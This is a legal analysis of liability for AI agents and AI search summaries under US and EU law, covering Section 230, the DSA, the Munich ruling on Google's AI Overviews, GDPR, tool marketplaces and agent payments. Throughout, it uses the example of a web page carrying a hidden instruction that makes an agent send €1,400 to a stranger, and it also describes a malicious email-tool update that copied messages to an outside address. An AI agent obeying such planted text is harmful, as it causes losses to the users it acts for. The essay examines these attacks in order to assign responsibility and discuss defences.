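The operator's safe-harbour defence is strongest when the error was in the source. If the agent tells the user that a named guide recommends a certain part, and the user buys it, the operator has passed on somebody else's information. But if the agent buys the part itself, the user can argue that the operator sold a purchasing service and performed it badly. The operator would reply that a duty to verify the part number is a duty to check other people's content. A court could accept either argument, but *Bolger* and *HomeAway* favour the user.

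In the misread-source case, the operator could cite *O'Kroley*, because the number was on the page, one row away from the right one, just as the damaging words were one case away from O'Kroley's name. But Google displayed an extract and left readers to interpret it. The agent instead concluded that the number belonged to this boiler, which is closer to removing the word "not".

A safe harbour would give the seller's operator little protection for the false message, even if the claim were based on what the message said. The operator's own agent stated that the user had approved the payment, and under the reasoning in *Bouck* that makes the statement the operator's content.

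The less familiar second part of Section 230 protects a service's good-faith decisions to block material it considers objectionable. The Ninth Circuit has applied it to security software that blocked another company's program. An operator whose filter wrongly blocked a legitimate repair site as malicious could probably rely on this protection if the site's owner sued.

### Copyright and Section 512

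If the agent copies a diagram from the repair guide into a leaflet for the user, and the photographer or artist sues, Section 230 offers no defence because it does not affect intellectual property law. The relevant safe harbours are in Section 512, which protects four activities: transmitting material, caching it temporarily, storing it for users, and directing people to it through tools such as indexes and links. A provider that qualifies owes no damages, although a court can still order it to block something.

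The conditions are stricter than those of Section 230. A provider must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. To use the protection for stored files or links, it must also remove infringing material promptly after a proper notice or once it becomes aware of the infringement, and it must not profit directly from infringement it can control.

Retrieval fits this scheme fairly well. A search tool points to a page at a known address, so the copyright owner can identify the page and the operator can stop its agents from linking to it. If a user uploads a pirated manual to an agent's workspace, the rule on stored files may apply. Training fits none of the four activities. The developer copies works on its own initiative to build a product and can't easily remove one author's work from the trained model. Developers therefore defend training mainly as fair use, the US rule that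 permits some copying without permission.

Even for retrieval, the protection covers only infringement that results from linking to a page, not the copy an agent makes when it pastes three pages of the guide into its answer. Henderson and colleagues point out that following a source more closely improves a system's chances under Section 230 but weakens its argument for fair use.

Awareness could also become a problem for operators. Courts have generally required a provider to know of specific infringements, and a search engine can plausibly deny having looked at most of the pages it lists, whereas an agent processes every page it uses. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that it knew nothing of the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. The judge found that "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman criticises the judge for passing too quickly over when a machine's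 processing counts as a company's knowledge. If courts applied the same reasoning to Section 512, an operator might be "aware" of piracy as soon as its agent opened an obviously pirated manual.

### Should Congress create a safe harbour for agents?

Henderson and colleagues would decide liability for AI-generated falsehoods by how the company designed the system, rather than adopt blanket immunity or blanket liability. They would give a safe harbour to companies that follow recognised best practices, which might include quoting sources directly on sensitive topics and correcting persistent errors after a complaint.

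Part of their case is that present law discourages companies from improving their systems, although Section 230 was meant to encourage them to clean up content. A company may be immune if its system repeats terrible advice word for word, but it risks losing that protection if it pays people to train the model to give better answers, because it then looks more like an author. A new safe harbour could remove that risk and give small operators, which cannot afford years of litigation, a clear list of what to do.

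Notices might also work better for agents than for ordinary chatbots. Henderson and colleagues point out that there is often nothing to take down, because a chatbot writes each answer afresh. But if an agent keeps recommending the wrong boiler part because of one bad guide, the operator can exclude that guide. Notices can be abused, however. People have used false copyright notices to suppress material they dislike, and a manufacturer might do the same to a guide that recommends a cheaper part.

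The case against immunity is stronger for an agent's actions than for its words. Under Section 230, victims can still sue the person who wrote the post. The person who planted an instruction for an agent usually can't be found, so immunity for the operator would often leave the user without compensation. Congress also had reason to fear that message boards, unable to check millions of posts, would delete anything doubtful. An agent's operator can prevent most large losses with a payment limit, without restricting anyone's speech.

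A safe harbour that depends on good practice would also overlap with negligence law, which already excuses an operator that took reasonable care. Its main benefit would be certainty, but when attack methods change faster than official standards, an operator could meet last year's standards and still be careless. Some legislators instead want to narrow the existing protection. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in 2023, would exclude generative AI from it.

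A narrow rule for information would be easier to justify. Congress could protect an operator whose agent accurately reports what a page contains, identifies the page and stops relying on it after a well-founded complaint. That would settle the doubtful cases in the middle of the scale and encourage operators to show their sources. The protection should end when the agent buys, pays or deletes, because the operator is then doing more than passing on what somebody else wrote.

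## Whether European hosting protection covers AI answers and agents

The European Union's safe harbour is narrower than Section 230. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, protects companies that handle other people's information only while they perform one of three technical roles. In May 2026 a Munich court ruled that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did not qualify for this protection. Four days later, a Berlin court described the same feature as a new format for search results.

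### Three protected roles

Under Article 4 of the DSA, a broadband provider is a "mere conduit" and is not liable for what it transmits if it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information. Article 5 protects caching, which means keeping temporary copies to make later transmissions more efficient. Article 6 protects hosting, which means storing information at the request of the user who supplied it.

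A host keeps its protection only while it does not know about the illegal content. To be protected from a claim for damages, it must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must quickly remove or block the content. Hosts must give people a way to report illegal content, and a notice counts as knowledge if a careful company could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store.

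A company can also lose the protection by getting too involved with the information it handles, because the EU's Court of Justice reserves the protection for services that process information neutrally, by technical and automatic means. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the court held that a marketplace plays an active role if it helps sellers improve the presentation of their offers, because that gives it knowledge of the offers or control over them. In a 2021 ruling, YouTube did not lose its protection merely by recommending content automatically. According to Recital 18 of the DSA, the protection does not cover information the company itself provides.

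| Role | Main condition | How an agent fits |
|---|---|---|
| Conduit | The company does not select or change the information | Badly, because the agent chooses pages and rewords them |
| Caching | The company keeps unaltered copies, only to speed up transmission | Only for the stored copies, not for what the agent does with them |
| Hosting | A user supplied the information and asked the company to store it | Well for the user's own files, badly for web pages |

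The last row is a problem for operators whether or not an agent is neutral, because someone who writes a repair guide hasn't asked the agent's operator to store the guide. Ordinary search engines have a similar difficulty, since the DSA mentions them without assigning them to one of the three roles.

A company that loses the protection is liable only if the claimant can point to a rule of national or EU law that the company has broken.

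### The Munich judgment

The claimants were a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints and one of its subsidiaries. In January 2026, Google showed two AI Overviews for searches that combined the name of their online shop with *Betrugsmasche* (scam), a word that its autocomplete suggested. Both began with "yes". They accused the publishers of dubious business practices, linked them to unrelated companies, and advised readers how to respond to the alleged scam. Both cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

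The publishers complained to Google by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process the email, and they then complained through an online form. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text. On May 28, one of Munich's regional courts ordered Google to stop making most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26).

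German law distinguishes between violating someone's rights directly and contributing to a violation indirectly. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts had long put search engines in the indirect group, so they were liable only after someone told them about an obvious violation. The Munich judges held Google directly liable because they considered the overviews its own content. They gave three main grounds.

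Besides links, the overviews contained newly worded answers to the question, with the material arranged under headings that none of the sources used. The judges attributed the results to Google because it had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms.

It mattered more to the judges that the overviews contained statements found in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies or accused them of frequently changing names.

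The remaining ground was a gap in legal protection. The publishers could not sue whoever wrote the linked pages over statements those writers had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would answer for a statement that only a careful check could show to be false.

The argument from missing sources is the strongest of these, because if a statement appears in no source, only the operator can be its author. The first ground would make many harmless rewordings the operator's own speech, since almost any summary, even an accurate one, uses its own words and structure.

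### Search, autocomplete and readers who could have checked

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court had refused to make search engines check pages in advance, because people need search engines to find their way around the internet and a search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. The Munich judges answered that the links already make the internet usable without AI Overviews. Google could also compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

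In the other decision, from 2013, the Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, but generally only once it knew of a violation. The Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond autocomplete because it supplies an answer.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German press law protects people from false headlines even if the article inside corrects them, because many readers see only the headline. The judges also said that the overviews gave no hint that they might be unreliable, and that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court had given much more weight to ChatGPT's warnings. A clear warning beside the answer might therefore help an operator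 in Munich, although the judges did not say so.

Google's free speech argument also failed. The judges classified the statement about dubious practices as an opinion, and German law protects even unreasonable opinions. But this opinion rested on a false connection with other companies. It also came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction, so the judges gave less weight to Google's interest in expressing it.

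Two of the publishers' requests failed. One concerned the statement that they worked with a certain debt collection company. The judges did not find this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers had not proved it was false. The other concerned an allegation that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a disreputable way. Readers might have drawn that conclusion, but neither overview stated it, and a court can't prohibit a statement Google did not make.

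The DSA plays a smaller part in the judgment than the headlines suggested. The judges held that Google could not use the hosting protection because it did more than host. But they pointed out that Article 6(4) lets courts order even a protected host to end a violation, so the defence would not have stopped this injunction. The German rule on notice was the real obstacle. The judges left open whether a duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains. They did not have to decide, since the publishers had complained. An operator that corrects a false answer after the first complaint could therefore still argue that it did everything required of it.

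The publishers also did not have to prove carelessness to get the injunction, because German law allows a person to demand an end to a violation regardless of fault. They would have had more to prove if they had asked for damages, which generally require fault.

### Frankfurt, Berlin and a possible appeal

In an earlier Frankfurt case, a group of doctors sued Google over an AI Overview that misdescribed a penis enlargement operation. They argued under competition law that Google was abusing its market power and drawing visitors away from them. On September 10, 2025, the regional court accepted that a false overview could unreasonably obstruct a business, but refused an injunction. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges found the text "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. According to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, they also left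 open whether the overview was Google's own statement or a collection of other people's information.

The outcomes differed in large part because the facts did. The Frankfurt text contained a mistake that its context softened, while the Munich texts contained accusations of fraud against named companies, backed by invented connections. The doctors also had to show an unreasonable obstruction of competition, which is harder to prove than a false and damaging statement.

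The Berlin ruling conflicts more directly with the Munich court's reasoning. A perfume company sued because Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, named cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes. LG Berlin II rejected the trademark and unfair competition claims in its *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026). It found that an ordinary user understands an AI Overview as a summary of search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. It also found that Google does not steer what the summaries contain, because that depends on which published information matches the user's question.

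Part of the disagreement comes from the law each court applied. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and a summary can be Google's own statement without being an advertisement for a perfume. The perfume company also didn't claim that the summary had invented the imitations. But the judges did disagree about control. The Munich court held Google responsible for the text because only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that this influence did not amount to control over the text.

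Munich has the better argument on invented statements. Berlin's explanation, that published information determines the answer, cannot be right when nobody published the statement.

In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker compares the two decisions and prefers Berlin's approach. The firm questions whether rewriting information in natural language should automatically make a company responsible for it, since search engines have always organised other people's information by automated means. It warns that such a rule could lead companies to suppress too much. It also finds support in an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which calls for transparency and risk management and does not treat providers as authors of every output. This support is weak, because a code about labelling AI content would not be expected to settle who is liable for a false statement.

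Academic reactions to the Munich ruling have been friendlier. Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam quoted by PPC Land, thinks its arguments are relevant to similar AI services. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the principle that a company is responsible for whatever its AI system tells the public. He cites Frankfurt, a Hamburg ruling about a claim a chatbot made up, and a May 2026 ruling from Hamm. "Convergence" is too strong a word, because Frankfurt left the central question open and Berlin answered it the other way.

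Google says that its overviews are designed to reflect what is already on the web, that the overwhelming majority are accurate, and that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The company said in June that it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final. No appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December.

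An appeal in the Munich case can only go as far as the higher regional court, because the Federal Court of Justice does not review preliminary injunctions. The Federal Court of Justice may address the subject sooner through the Hamm case, in which the judges allowed an appeal. But that case concerned a cosmetic medicine company whose own chatbot was asked about its directors' qualifications. Like Air Canada's chatbot, it gave information about its own company, so the court could decide the case without saying much about agents that read other parties' web pages.

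### When the agent repeats a false page faithfully

Suppose a web page falsely calls a plumber a fraud, and an agent accurately summarises the page for its user. Here the statement has a source, and the plumber can sue its author if the author can be found. Two of the Munich court's three grounds therefore do not apply or are much weaker.

The argument that the operator could have checked is weaker when an AI summary accurately repeats a web page's false accusation against a plumber. Comparing the summary with the page would show only that they match. To discover that the accusation is false, the operator would have to investigate the plumber, and the Federal Court of Justice refused to demand that kind of work of search engines.

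The judgment also covers statements that the AI overview may not have invented. Google had submitted customer reviews and forum posts complaining about the publishers' service, and argued that some of the statements came from them. The judges accepted that this might be true of claims such as unanswered letters and repeated demands for payment. They still held Google responsible, because the overview had turned the reviews into statements of its own that did not appear in them word for word. Google then had to show that the statements were true, and complaints from unknown reviewers were not enough.

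The judgment seems to go too far here. "Three reviewers say the company ignored their letters" and "the company ignores letters" both summarize the same reviews, but only the first attributes the accusation to the reviewers. An operator should be directly responsible for the second, because it has presented an accusation as fact. For the first, it would be enough to hold the operator responsible after a well-founded complaint. Attribution would not always protect the operator, since German law can also hold people responsible for spreading someone else's false statement, but it gives the operator a much better case.

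Many AI answers may not be faithful summaries of their sources. An analysis by the start-up Oumi, described by The Decoder, found that Google's overviews were correct 91% of the time with the Gemini 3 model, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. An unsupported answer rarely harms anyone if it is correct, but if it is wrong, the operator cannot show that the error came from a linked page.

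An agent that repeats the repair guide's wrong part number damages nobody's reputation, so the rights that protected the publishers are irrelevant. The user with the flooded kitchen would have to rely on negligence, product liability or the contract with the operator. The Munich court's reasoning would help the user only by making it harder for the operator to call the answer somebody else's information.

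### When the agent acts

The DSA exempts companies from liability for information they transmit or store. Paying a stranger €1,400 is not transmitting or storing information, just as it is not publishing under Section 230. To claim the exemption, the operator would have to show that it was acting as a conduit, cache or host when it paid, and it was not.

The protection applies to an activity, not to a company as a whole. An operator that stores its users' files hosts them, so if a user uploads a pirated boiler manual, Article 6 can protect the operator until it learns of the manual. The same operator may have no protection when its agent uses the manual to order a part.

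The argument about control in the Munich case applies to an agent's actions at least as well as to words, because the operator introduced the agent, gave it the payment tool and can change its permissions. However, Google's users had only typed a search, while the user of a shopping agent has asked for a purchase. If the agent buys exactly what the user requested and the purchase infringes someone's rights, the user's decision matters in a way it did not in the Munich case.

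### The AI Act's "provider" and the directive that never came

The Munich judges found that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, did not govern the publishers' claim. The act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority but does not change their existing rights in court. Yet when the judges attributed the overviews to Google, they added that Google was also the "provider" under Article 3(3) of the act, meaning a person or company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

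PPC Land regards this as a notable step that bases responsibility for AI output on national civil law. The remark is only a short one in brackets, and the judgment would stand without it because the judges had already relied on Google's control of the system. Under the definition, an operator that builds a shopping agent on another company's model and sells it under its own name is the provider of the agent, while the model's developer is the provider of the model. If courts borrow this definition, they will often look to the operator first.

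In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover fault-based claims for compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused what the AI did or failed to do. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault and show that the AI's output caused the damage.

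The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The publishers would have gained nothing from the directive, since they sought an injunction and did not have to prove fault. The user who lost €1,400 might have benefited, because the directive would have applied wherever national law allowed a fault-based claim for purely financial losses, which the new product liability directive does not cover. That user must now prove under ordinary national rules that the operator's carelessness led to the payment.

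### Who controls personal data on the pages an agent reads

Web pages often contain personal data, such as a plumber's name or a reviewer's medical history. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), most duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. The GDPR did not apply in the Munich case because it protects only natural persons and the claimants were companies. Google nevertheless argued that it was not responsible for the data processing because it only displayed other people's information.

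That argument would be hard to maintain against an individual. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine is a controller of the personal data on the pages it indexes, even though others published them. An operator whose agent searches the web, selects pages and extracts names from them does much the same.

The court went further in *Russmedia*, decided on December 2, 2025. Somebody had placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace was a controller together with the advertiser, partly because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and its terms gave it broad rights to reuse them.

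The marketplace should therefore have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's consent. The hosting protection did not exempt it from these duties. The ruling concerned the older E-Commerce Directive, but the DSA also leaves data protection law untouched, so the result would probably be the same today.

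*Russmedia* would be hard for agents to comply with if applied literally. A marketplace can hold back an advertisement until it has checked it, but an agent has to read a page to find out whether it contains somebody's medical history. The Court of Justice's earlier ruling on search engines, *GC and Others* (2019), offers a more workable approach. It applied the restrictions on sensitive data only within a search engine's powers and capabilities, and mainly after a person had asked for a link to be removed. An agent that reads a page for one user resembles a search engine, but if it posts what it found on a public website, *Russmedia* is the closer precedent.

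The user's role depends on the task. Someone looking for a boiler part at home is usually exempt, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities. That exemption does not extend to the company that provides the service. An employer that uses an agent to research job applicants is a controller. The operator may then be only a processor, which handles data on the employer's instructions, but it becomes a controller if it uses the retrieved pages for its own purposes. The developer's role depends on whether it receives the data and what it does with them.

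If a planted instruction makes an agent send a customer's address to a thief, the controller cannot simply blame the thief. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax authority, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not prove that the controller's security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove it was adequate. To avoid paying compensation, the controller must show that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The customer can also claim for non-material harm, which may include a well-founded fear that someone will misuse the address. The customer is better off than under the new product liability directive, which does not cover the leak.

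## What page authors, web hosts and tool makers answer for

A customer whose address leaked can at least identify the company that controlled the data. The people who supply what an agent reads are often harder to reach, and most owe strangers much less. If the page's author, its host and the makers of the agent's tools all pay nothing, contracts, payment rules and insurance policies largely determine who bears the loss.

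### Authors who make honest mistakes

Someone who prints the wrong part number in a free repair guide usually isn't liable to a stranger whose kitchen floods as a result. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

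The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product, although national law might still allow a claim for carelessness.

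Such claims are hard to win. US courts are reluctant to hold that a writer owes a duty to every reader, partly out of concern for free speech. They are more willing to find a duty when a professional advises a particular client. If the wrong number came from the boiler manufacturer's own parts list, the owner of the flooded kitchen would have a better case, because a manufacturer is responsible for the instructions it supplies with its products.

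The use of an agent may even help the author. If the guide tells readers to confirm the number with the manufacturer but the agent reports only the number, the author can argue that the agent read the warning on the user's behalf and that ignoring it was not the author's fault.

### Authors who plant instructions

Hiding a payment instruction for agents to obey is probably a crime. A 2019 EU directive on payment fraud requires member states to punish people who, for unlawful gain, intentionally cause a transfer of money by entering computer data without right. The attacker doesn't have to deceive a human, so the offence can apply even when only software read the text.

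US prosecutors would probably start with wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money by false pretences using electronic communications. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a less certain fit. Someone who planted text on a web page could argue, as Perplexity did against Amazon, that steering an agent differs from entering the computers it contacts. Another part of the statute punishes people who knowingly transmit a command and thereby intentionally damage a computer. Text that makes an agent delete files fits that description, but text that makes it send a €1,400 payment does not, because the computers involved still work.

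The victim can also sue the attacker for the money, but first has to find them. The attacker may have posted the text from a throwaway account or broken into somebody else's website, and the receiving account may be in another person's name. In the United States, the victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the host to hand over account records. That would soon cost more than €1,400, and the attacker may be abroad or have spent the money. Liability insurance generally won't cover the loss, because it excludes harm the insured person intended.

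The operator is much easier to find than the attacker. It has a known name and address, probably has some money, and may hold the only record of what the agent read. People who are harmed therefore tend to bring claims against the operator instead of the attacker, even when everyone agrees that the attacker is more to blame.

### What a host must do after a complaint

Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), US courts have generally held that Section 230 protects a host from liability for leaving someone else's content up, even after it learns of the content from a complaint. In the EU, a host can lose its protection if it doesn't act quickly on a sufficiently clear complaint about illegal content.

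Whether a planted instruction is illegal content depends on context. The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. A request to pay €1,400 into a certain account isn't illegal in itself, since ordinary invoices contain such requests. It becomes illegal when it is connected with an attempted fraud, and hiding it from human readers is good evidence of that connection.

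Other hidden text is harder to classify. A job applicant might hide a line that asks screening software to rate the application highly, and a security researcher might publish a harmless test page with hidden text. A host can't tell whether text is unlawful just because it is hidden, but it can still remove the text if its terms forbid hidden text.

A complaint about a planted instruction should quote the hidden text and say where it sits in the page's code, because a moderator who opens the page will see nothing wrong. Some sites also serve one version to people and another to software, in which case the host needs the copy the agent received.

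Removing the text protects only later visitors. The first user lost €1,400 before anyone complained, so that user will have little claim against a host that knew nothing. A later victim has a better case if the host ignored a clear warning, but must still show that the host broke a rule of national law.

### When a tool is part of the agent

In *Winter*, the judges contrasted books with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They compared a chart to a compass and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product. A pilot uses a chart as equipment, whereas an encyclopedia reader studies someone's account of a subject.

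By that reasoning, a database that takes a boiler's model number and returns one part number resembles a chart, while a search engine that returns ten repair guides is more like a library. The EU's new product liability directive draws a similar line. Under the directive, information alone is not a product, but a connected digital service, such as a live traffic feed for a navigation system, can be a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

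Responsibility also depends on who connected the tool. If the operator built the parts database into its shopping agent, the database's maker probably supplied a component of the operator's product. If the user found the database online and added it without the operator's involvement, the operator has a good argument that the database is not part of its product.

In August 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island went further and let product liability claims proceed against the maker of Tip411, a service that passes anonymous tips to police. According to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, a man sued after false tips led officers to confront him aggressively. The court allowed his claims because they concerned the tool's design and the lack of warnings and training. Eric Goldman, who writes the blog, thinks the ruling was clearly wrong because Section 230 protects services that pass on messages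 without editing them. If other courts follow the ruling, the maker of a search tool for agents might have to defend its failure to mark strangers' text as untrusted.

The payment service that moved the €1,400 is in a stronger position because it did what the agent told it to. The user would have a much better claim if the service had offered a spending limit and failed to enforce it.

A tool can also be malicious. In September 2025, the firm Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, had worked normally in earlier versions but then began sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. The package's developer is responsible in much the same way as someone who plants an instruction, and may be just as hard to find, so the victim may turn to whoever listed the tool.

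### Tool marketplaces and the EZ Lynk ruling

An important recent US ruling on software marketplaces involved EZ Lynk, which sells a device that plugs into a car's diagnostic port. Drivers use it to download and install software called "tunes", which outside companies write and EZ Lynk stores online. Many were "delete tunes", which disable a car's emissions controls. The US government sued EZ Lynk under the Clean Air Act, but a district court dismissed the case under Section 230 because other companies had created the tunes.

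The Second Circuit revived the lawsuit in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). According to the complaint, EZ Lynk had worked with a maker of delete tunes about two years before the product launched in 2016. Representatives of both companies ran a Facebook group where members discussed deleting emissions controls in hundreds of posts, and some said EZ Lynk's support staff had helped. The judges inferred that EZ Lynk had deliberately courted makers of delete tunes and worked with them to make sure their software ran on its system. If so, it had contributed materially to the unlawful software and lost its immunity.

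EZ Lynk also argued that its system had no effect on emissions without the tunes. The judges rejected this because drivers obtained and installed the tunes through the system. The judges were interpreting the Clean Air Act, so this part of the ruling doesn't settle what responsibility an agent's operator has for an outside tool. But it shows that splitting a product between several companies won't always protect the one that sells the platform.

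The judges ruled before either side had gathered evidence, and noted that the facts might turn out differently. They also left open whether software counts as "information" under Section 230. They cited *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a case about a malicious program in Apple's App Store. The Ninth Circuit held in that case that software does count, and treated Apple's decisions to approve, monitor or leave up the program as protected publishing.

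Goldman suggests that all app stores work with developers to make their software compatible. The law firm Proskauer's *Two Notable Tech Law Decisions That Closed Out the Summer* also describes implications for app stores, marketplaces and generative AI. The concern is fair, because the judges did not say how much collaboration is too much. But the allegations went well beyond ordinary compatibility work, such as publishing technical requirements for every developer. They included giving early access to a company whose software disables legally required equipment.

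Tool registries mostly stay on the safer side of that line because they do little vetting. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. When its official registry opened in September 2025, it checked that publishers controlled the account or web domain under which they listed a tool. It left security scanning to others, such as the sites that store the code. Its moderators removed malware, spam, illegal content and tools that did not work at all, but not tools that merely had security weaknesses. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do review tools before listing them in the directories for their own assistants.

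Neither approach would reliably have caught postmark-mcp, which became malicious in an update. Removing such a tool from a registry also leaves installed copies running. Registries would help users more by checking every new version and warning operators that had already installed a bad one.

A marketplace that advertises its vetting could face claims based on its own promises, as Meta did in *Calise*. It can avoid that risk by promising nothing, which gives it some reason to vet less. Courts could reduce this problem by treating compatibility checks and malware scans as ordinary publishing and reserving liability for marketplaces that seek out harmful tools.

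Taking a share of payments may also weaken Section 230 protection. In an appeal brief, Meta (2026) describes a case about casino-style games on its platform in which players could buy virtual chips. The district court held that Section 230 protected Meta for hosting and promoting the games, but not for facilitating the purchases. By the same reasoning, a tool marketplace might be protected for listing a payment tool but not for processing the payments.

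### The operator's and the developer's terms

If the user seeks the €1,400 from the operator, the operator will probably cite its terms. OpenAI's US consumer terms have for years capped the company's liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. Consumers in the EU have more protection because unfair terms don't bind them.

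An operator that refunds the user will struggle to recover the money from the model's developer. Developers often promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers, but those promises don't extend to a payment an agent made to a thief. Many developers also require operators to compensate them for claims about the operators' own applications. A large operator may negotiate better terms, but a small one usually accepts the standard ones.

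### Cards, bank transfers and digital currency

For a loss of €1,400, the rules of the payment system may matter more than any lawsuit. Card networks distinguish between payments started by the cardholder and payments started later by a merchant with the cardholder's prior permission. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that an agent's purchase fits neither category well. The user may be asleep when the agent pays, and may never have dealt with the shop.

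Visa released a framework for such payments on April 18, 2026, Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) report in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's rules now require agents to verify identity and use a special token in place of the card number, while Mastercard's public rules did not mention agents. Mastercard does sell products for agents, including one that lets businesses set spending limits, which Mastercard says software will enforce.

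These rules help identify the agent, but they don't determine who pays when a genuine agent makes a bad purchase. FBT Gibbons describe a consumer whose agent buys the wrong filter at twice the price. US law on electronic transfers may treat the payment as authorised, because the consumer gave the agent access to the account. The user who lost €1,400 to a stranger's planted instruction has a better argument, since they never gave the stranger any authority.

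| How the money left | Where the user can turn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment to an honest shop | The card issuer | The shop delivered what the agent ordered |
| Bank transfer to a stranger | The bank | The bank may argue that the user authorised it |
| Stablecoin payment | The operator | The user has no standard right to a reversal |

In the EU, if the user did not consent to the payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The user may have to cover up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. Banks in the euro area must also check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it does not. The warning helps only if it reaches the user or makes the agent stop.

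Stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money, offer users the least protection. Some payment systems for agents, such as Coinbase's x402, use them to settle purchases instantly. Issuers can sometimes freeze funds, but FBT Gibbons points out that they usually do so at the request of courts or the police. An operator that gives its agent this payment method takes away one of the user's best chances of recovering the money and should expect to answer for that choice.

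American Express plans to cover some of these losses. An executive named Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that nobody had worked out how to handle a dispute in which the agent erred but the shop and the cardholder did not. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limit the protection to certain US credit cards and to agents that have registered with the company and sent it a record of what the cardholder intended to buy. In April, PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents* described the protection as still to come.

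An American Express customer whose registered agent paid €1,400 instead of €200 would have a record that contradicts the payment, but would still need to show that obeying hidden text was an eligible agent error. The programme would not cover a user whose agent made a bank transfer.

### Signed payment mandates

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard that Google introduced, uses one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. The user can sign the final order, or sign limits in advance and let the agent shop alone.

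Suppose the user signs a mandate for a boiler part costing at most €200. The agent finds a part, and the shop sends the agent a signed description of the order. The agent adds its own signature and presents the mandates. The shop checks that the order meets the user's limits, and the company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment. Both must use conventional software for these checks, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker.

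A €1,400 payment would fail these checks. A stranger with only an account number would also have no signed order for the agent to present. However, an attacker might make the agent place seven €200 orders with the same mandate. The protocol forbids this reuse, but a hijacked agent may not obey. The company that holds the payment details therefore needs to track which mandates it has already accepted.

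Like any spending limit, mandates do little to prevent the floods, and they may hurt the user's case. An earlier version of AP2 describes an agent that picks the wrong item, which the user then approves. The signed order shows that the user accepted the item, even if they could not have known the part number was wrong. If the agent bought something outside the user's limits without asking, the difference between the mandate and the order supports the user's case.

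The earlier version also proposes that a user, merchant or card issuer should usually be responsible, and the agent only in exceptional cases. Its scenarios are intended as a guide, not a binding contract, and each payment network can set its own rules. The current version doesn't cover dispute resolution, so mandates can prove what the user approved, but another party must still decide who pays.

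### Insurance that excludes generative AI

An operator that has to pay may seek cover from its insurer. Many US businesses carry general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage they cause to others. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

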